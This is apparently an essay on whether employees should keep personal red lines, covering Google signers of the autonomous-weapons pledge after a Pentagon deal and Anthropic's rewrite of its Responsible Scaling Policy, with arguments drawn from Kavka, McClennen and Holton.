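In 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The signers called for laws against these weapons and promised that, until such laws existed, they would not take part in or support their development, manufacture, trade or use. More than 5,000 people signed, including Google's Jeff Dean and all of DeepMind's founders, among them Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. DeepMind also signed as an organisation.

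Google's contract with the Pentagon gives the company no veto, and the limits on autonomous weapons aren't binding. But those limits cover target selection, so Google hasn't openly agreed to supply an autonomous weapon. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* adds that the reporting doesn't establish that Google's models select targets on their own. A signer at Google can therefore say nobody has shown a breach.

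But outsiders may never be able to show that a line was crossed, and if Andreas Kirsch is right about how little Google can track, Google may not be able to either. A signer who waits for proof may therefore never act, even if their line has been crossed. Turner thinks agreeing not to look doesn't relieve anyone of responsibility.

Whether the deal broke the pledge depends mostly on what "support" means. If it means knowingly supplying AI for such a weapon, no public evidence shows a breach. If it also means supplying AI to a military that wants these weapons, after giving up the right to refuse, the deal broke the pledge. The broader reading seems closer to what people signed, because they promised to stay out of the trade in these weapons as well as their use, and wrote that they were holding themselves to a high standard. That reading needs a limit, since a company that sells the Pentagon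 office chairs also supports it in some sense. Supplying AI is more direct support than that, because the AI could select the targets itself.

### Who stayed and who left

Hassabis, Dean and Legg were all still at Google when Turner published his account in July. Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026) reports that Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind in August but stayed on as its chairman. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) says the change was part of a restructuring that followed delayed models and several prominent departures.

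Dean's departure became public on the same day, 100 days after the press reported the Pentagon deal. He left to start Discovery Loop, which will build AI models that improve themselves with little human help. Engadget reports that Google is investing in the company and will provide its cloud computing. Dean said he and his co-founders wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up. Turner still welcomed the news and thinks Dean has now honoured his pledge. Dean may be keeping it, since he no longer works on Gemini. But if he would have left for the start-up anyway, the pledge had no effect on what he did.

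The clearest example of someone following through is René Mayrhofer, the Android security director. On 18 May, three weeks after the news of the deal, he sent colleagues a farewell letter calling his departure "unavoidable". According to Mint's *Google promised never to build AI weapons*, he wrote that he was a pacifist who had decided long ago not to work for militaries engaged in offensive warfare. He could easily have argued that Google hadn't crossed this red line, because his own job had little to do with the Pentagon. Business Today's *Google Management has lost its moral compass!* (2026) reports that his notice period ran until 31 August so that he could hand over his projects.

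But on an equally strict reading, Google might have crossed his line earlier. It was already selling cloud and AI services to Israel under a $1.2 billion contract shared with Amazon, and Biddle reports that Israel's military uses those services. Google has maintained that it didn't intend the contract for sensitive weapons or intelligence work. Mayrhofer had a tenured professorship in Austria, so he probably gave up less security than most people would. He also had other complaints, including Google's retreat from its climate goals. Setting a line in advance probably helped him leave, but we can't tell from his case how much.

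Kirsch told Business Insider in April that he was "incredibly ashamed" of Google's decision, but he did not resign until October. Sofia Liguori, who also left in October, told the BBC that colleagues were scared of retaliation if they spoke up. Google says it has channels for raising concerns and prohibits retaliation, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. An employee who says nothing may have accepted the deal, but may also be frightened or looking for another job.

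### Explain, renounce or quit

Turner thinks someone who signed the pledge has three honest options. They can explain publicly why staying at Google is consistent with it, say that they no longer hold it and why, or quit. He doesn't think they can stay, leave their name on the pledge and say nothing.

A signer who takes the first option should explain why this deal doesn't break the pledge and say what would. For example, they might write that they would leave if they learned that Gemini selects targets without a person approving each attack. If their explanation could justify any contract, they would in effect be giving up the pledge without admitting it.

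Renouncing the pledge can be reasonable, even if it may sound worse, because people learn things in eight years. Hassabis came fairly close to renouncing it in an interview after Google dropped its bans on weapons and surveillance in 2025. He said that the world had become much more dangerous and that companies needed to work with governments. That could be a reason to drop the pledge, but he was talking about Google's own principles, and he added that nothing about them had changed. The interview therefore doesn't show whether he still holds the pledge.

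Quitting is the clearest way to settle the matter, but Turner's list leaves little room for someone who wants to stay and push for change. A signer could announce that they think the deal violates the pledge and that they will stay until the end of the year to seek binding limits. This combines an explanation with a new red line. Such an announcement would be hard for a junior engineer who fears retaliation, but much easier for a chief scientist.

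### Why did Anthropic give up its promise to pause?

Under its old Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. It removed that general commitment in version 3, released in February 2026.

| | Before version 3 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall short | Pause or delay until they are ready | Weigh the risks and explain the decision; some commitments to pause remain if Anthropic is in the lead |
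| If a competitor goes ahead without safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own, but would admit the danger and press the US government to act | Anthropic may proceed, but must compare its risks with competitors' and record what it did to warn the public |
| How Anthropic chooses its safety goals | By what would keep the risk low | By what is ambitious but achievable |
| What it publishes | Reports tied to particular danger levels | Regular risk reports that also cover models used only inside the company |

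Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and later led the rewrite at Anthropic. He thinks the old commitments worked well when the company could meet them. For example, Anthropic had promised strong protection against people tricking its models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. Keeping that promise required work from many teams with other priorities, and he doubts they would have done it without the policy.

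The next level was much harder because it would have required Anthropic to protect its models from theft by state-backed hackers. Its leaders thought the models might become capable enough to need this protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it in time without pausing, perhaps for years. He says the goal no longer created much urgency because it seemed out of reach.

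Karnofsky also thinks the promise made it harder to judge risks honestly. Anthropic would have to stop if staff concluded that a model had crossed the next danger level, so they were under enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He doesn't believe staff made any unreasonable calls, but he says he felt the pressure. This is a good argument against tying a severe penalty to a judgement the company makes about itself. But removing the penalty wasn't necessarily the best answer, because Anthropic could have given the judgement to outsiders instead.

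Tests can also leave the danger unclear for a long time. In May 2025, Anthropic added stronger safeguards because it could no longer show that its models posed a low risk of helping to make weapons. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company pausing alone in such a situation would seem to be raising a false alarm, while less careful competitors carried on.

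He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a large financial interest in the company's success. That is a reason to examine his argument closely but not to dismiss it, particularly since he explained it in enough detail for critics to answer.

### Was it a revised plan or a broken promise?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Some employees also told Habryka that Anthropic was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers.

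In an earlier online argument, a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger dismissed the complaint, pointing to the written commitment and calling its conditions very clear. After the rewrite, he said he had meant only that the policy made clear where the lines were, and hadn't claimed that Anthropic would never move them. His distinction is accurate, but a reader in 2023 who wanted to know whether Anthropic would really stop could easily have taken him to mean that it would.

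Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Karnofsky expected large changes from the start and wishes people would judge each revision on its merits. But he accepts that many people thought Anthropic was binding itself, and that the company is responsible for that impression.

Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still thinks people should hold the company to account for breaking a promise. These positions are compatible because a company can have a good reason to drop a policy and still answer to the people who relied on its promise. Critics say that some people chose careers, or decided how far to support Anthropic, because of the pause commitment. Karnofsky replies that he has seen surprisingly few specific examples of who promised what and who relied on it. Habryka's conversations are one example of who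 promised what, though only his account of them is public.

Even some harsh critics give Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had a model that the old policy would have required it to hold back. But changing the policy early also let the company avoid the choice the old policy was meant for, between keeping its word and releasing a model.

### Why Hatfield-Dodds stayed

One of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's red lines was a severe or wilful violation of the RSP, or misleading the public about it. A reader later asked why he didn't count the version 3 rewrite as a violation. The reader couldn't see the point of the line if a company could remove its central commitment without crossing it.

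Hatfield-Dodds answered that "updating and violating a policy are completely different actions". Besides retaliating against employees who report violations and withholding too much from outside reviewers, he gave three more examples of what would count:

- Anthropic releases a risky model on the grounds that it adds little to the danger from competitors, without approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
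- Anthropic breaks the commitments to pause that still apply if it is in the lead.
- Anthropic knowingly puts misleading content in a risk report.

He also said a bad update could make him leave under one of his other lines, if he came to think Anthropic was bad for the world or lost trust in its leaders. He didn't think this update was bad. He thought following the old policy wouldn't have led to good outcomes, partly because governments had done less about catastrophic risks than he had hoped in 2023 and 2024.

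Another critic pressed Hatfield-Dodds on the second half of his line. The critic thought most people had understood the policy to mean that Anthropic would not release dangerous systems, not that it would refrain only until it publicly changed its mind. Anthropic had either let the public be misled, if that understanding was wrong, or broken a commitment, if it was right. Karnofsky's admission about the false impression makes the first possibility hard to dismiss. Hatfield-Dodds could still reply that letting a false impression stand is less serious than deliberately creating one, but his original wording didn't settle whether the less serious fault would cross his line.

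### Sound judgement or drift?

There is a good case that Hatfield-Dodds judged soundly. His line covered violations, and a public revision isn't a violation in the ordinary sense. He had other lines for bad revisions, and he considered them and gave his reasons. Even Habryka, who has no obvious interest in defending Anthropic, thinks the old policy had to be dropped.

The case for drift starts with his line against violating the policy. All of his examples concern the new policy. If Anthropic loosened the RSP every year and always obeyed the latest version, it would never cross that line. Only his two broader lines would remain, and they offer little protection against drift. The case also rests on his having worked at Anthropic since 2021 and having reached the same conclusion as its leaders.

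The fact that he accepted version 3 is weak evidence of whether he has drifted. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a long-serving employee has drifted. Suppose also that an employee who has drifted would accept the new policy 95 percent of the time, and one who hasn't would accept it 60 percent of the time, because there are good arguments for it. Learning that the employee accepted it should raise the outsider's estimate only to about 40 percent.

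Older statements would be more useful. If an employee criticised the pause commitment before the company turned against it, they probably didn't change their mind to suit the company. Karnofsky does fairly well on this test. His early proposals with METR included an exception for when competitors were careless, and Habryka says Karnofsky's comments to him on the subject have been consistent over the years. Another reader disagrees, citing a report in which Karnofsky recommended delaying AI development if safeguards weren't ready. Hatfield-Dodds may have notes that show what he thought of the commitment in, say, 2024.

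He could also name in advance a revision, as opposed to a violation, that would make him leave, such as ending outside review of the risk reports. If Anthropic later made that revision and he stayed, drift would become a much more likely explanation. He has said he is unlikely to find more public debate a good use of his time, which is understandable given how hostile some of it has been, but he could make this prediction privately to a friend.

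### Can someone intend to do what they will have no reason to do?

An employee may be sure that the company has crossed her line and still think that leaving would now be a mistake. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether it can be rational to keep a resolution in that situation.

In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983), a billionaire offers someone a million dollars to intend, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make them very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check at midnight, and if it finds the intention, the money will be in their account by morning. They don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

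They know tonight that by tomorrow afternoon they will already have the money or have missed it, and that drinking the toxin will only make them ill. Kavka concluded that they can't form the intention, because people can't sincerely intend something they know they will have no reason to do. The rules forbid creating a reason, such as by betting a friend that they will drink it.

A red line can have the same structure. Suppose the researcher tells managers she would resign over an untested launch, mainly so that they will take more care. Like the million dollars, this benefit comes before she has to do anything. If the company launches anyway, the threat has failed, and resigning won't undo the launch. If she can foresee this, Kavka's argument suggests that she can't sincerely intend to resign, so her red line is a bluff.

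She can avoid the problem by choosing a line that will still give her a reason to leave after the company crosses it. An untested launch may be good evidence that the company will take worse risks later. It may also give her something specific to tell a regulator, or make her unwilling to keep contributing to the work. She can also create reasons, which Kavka's rules don't allow, such as by promising a friend that she will give a year's pay to charity if the company crosses her line and she stays.

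### Keeping to a plan because it was the best plan

Edward McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that a person can rationally carry out a plan because they adopted it, even if they would choose differently when starting afresh. He called this resolute choice and contrasted it with deciding anew at each step and with choosing only plans one expects to carry out.

The earlier model of leaving and waiting illustrates the stakes, though its numbers are invented. Suppose the researcher has a 60 percent chance of following through if she is not resolute.

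| How she chooses | What she does | Value in points |
|---|---|---|
| Decides anew at each step | Waits, and may talk herself into staying after a breach | 29 |
| Predicts that she might not follow through | Leaves now | 40 |
| Is resolute | Waits, and leaves if there is a breach | 55 |

Someone who can be resolute does better than someone who can't, and doesn't need a friend, a bet or a penalty to hold her to the plan. McClennen thought this was a good reason to consider resoluteness rational.

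Critics object that this argument only shows why she should want to be a resolute person. Once the line is crossed, she has already had the benefit of waiting, and the question is whether leaving is best now. If staying really is better, leaving because of last year's plan looks like finishing a bad meal because you paid for it.

But the researcher knows only that staying seems better to her, at a time when she has several motives for thinking so. In the model, resigning over a breach is worth 100 points and staying regardless does 30 points of harm, so wrongly staying loses 130. Suppose that wrongly leaving would lose 40. She should then resign as she planned unless she is more than about 76 percent confident that staying is better. If wrongly leaving would also lose 130, the threshold would fall to 50 percent, and her red line would give her no extra reason to leave.

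McClennen's argument works best when nothing important has changed except her preferences. If the evaluators told her that they had secretly agreed to the early launch, she would have learned something her plan didn't allow for, and resoluteness wouldn't require her to ignore it.

### When should a resolution be reopened?

Richard Holton gives a fuller account of when to think again in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009). He describes a resolution as an intention someone forms to withstand desires or doubts they expect to have later. He thinks weakness of will is giving up a resolution too easily, whereas people usually think of it as acting against one's best judgement.

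Temptation can change what people think as well as what they want. Someone who has resolved to run before work may lie in bed on a cold morning and sincerely conclude that rest would be better for them. If they reconsider the resolution then, they will probably reach the wrong answer. Holton therefore thinks it is rational to have a habit of not reconsidering resolutions. A person can still remind themselves of the resolution and their reasons for it without reopening the question.

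Broadly, a person should reconsider a resolution if the reasons for it no longer apply or if circumstances differ in an important way from what they expected, but not merely because they feel the temptation it was meant to guard against.

When she set her line, the researcher could have predicted most of her reasons for staying. Companies often apologise and offer unhappy employees better jobs, and people who like their colleagues usually conclude that they can do more good by staying. None of this is a reason to reconsider resigning. She would have a reason if the company had launched early to replace an older model with a dangerous fault. She had probably not imagined that, and she feared that the company would add to the danger by skipping tests.

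Holton's test gives a mixed result for Anthropic. The old policy already covered the case of competitors without safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own, but it would publicly admit the danger. Careless competitors were therefore a poor reason to rewrite the policy. A better reason is that Anthropic learned how hard it is to show whether a model is dangerous. For Google's signers, a more dangerous world might be a new circumstance, but the fear that a rival country would build autonomous weapons first was already an obvious objection to the pledge in 2018.

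The habit Holton recommends is also riskier for a resignation than for a morning run. Someone who runs when they should have rested can rest the next day, but an insider can rarely get her job back. And she must judge for herself whether a circumstance is new, so drift can affect that judgement too. A reasonable compromise is for her to spend the 30 days checking what happened, and to stay only if a friend with no stake in the company agrees that she has found something she couldn't have foreseen. If the friend isn't convinced, she should leave even if she disagrees.

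### What does an ignored line cost?

Turner warns that an ignored pledge makes the next one worth less. The same applies to red lines, and a person could lose credibility quickly. Suppose managers think there is a 50 percent chance that an employee is someone who keeps her commitments. Such a person leaves 90 percent of the time when the company crosses her line, and anyone else leaves 10 percent of the time. The managers therefore start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that she would leave. If the company crosses her line and she stays, they should lower the chance that she is someone who keeps her commitments to 10 percent, and the chance that she leaves next time to 18 percent.

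Her colleagues may lose credibility too, if managers think people who set red lines are much alike. Her own resolve may also weaken. The psychiatrist George Ainslie has argued that people treat their own choices as precedents, so someone who makes one exception expects to make others. If he is right, an exception can weaken her commitment even to a line that nobody else knows about.

This gives the researcher a reason to leave that didn't come up when she asked only whether she would do more good by staying. It also partly answers Kavka, because the damage to her credibility is still in the future when the time comes to act. But it is only one consideration among several. If she is the only person who can fix a dangerous fault, it would be foolish to leave just to keep her future threats credible. And if she worded the line badly, leaving over it is a poor way to show that she keeps her word.

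Giving a reason for staying can limit the damage to the researcher's credibility. Suppose a person who keeps her commitments is four times as likely as anyone else to have a convincing reason for staying. If the researcher gives one, the managers should raise their estimate that she will leave next time from 18 percent to about 35 percent. That is still well below the original 50 percent, so the explanation restores only part of her credibility. To be convincing, it would have to include the fact that changed her mind and a new line specific enough that others could tell if she broke it.
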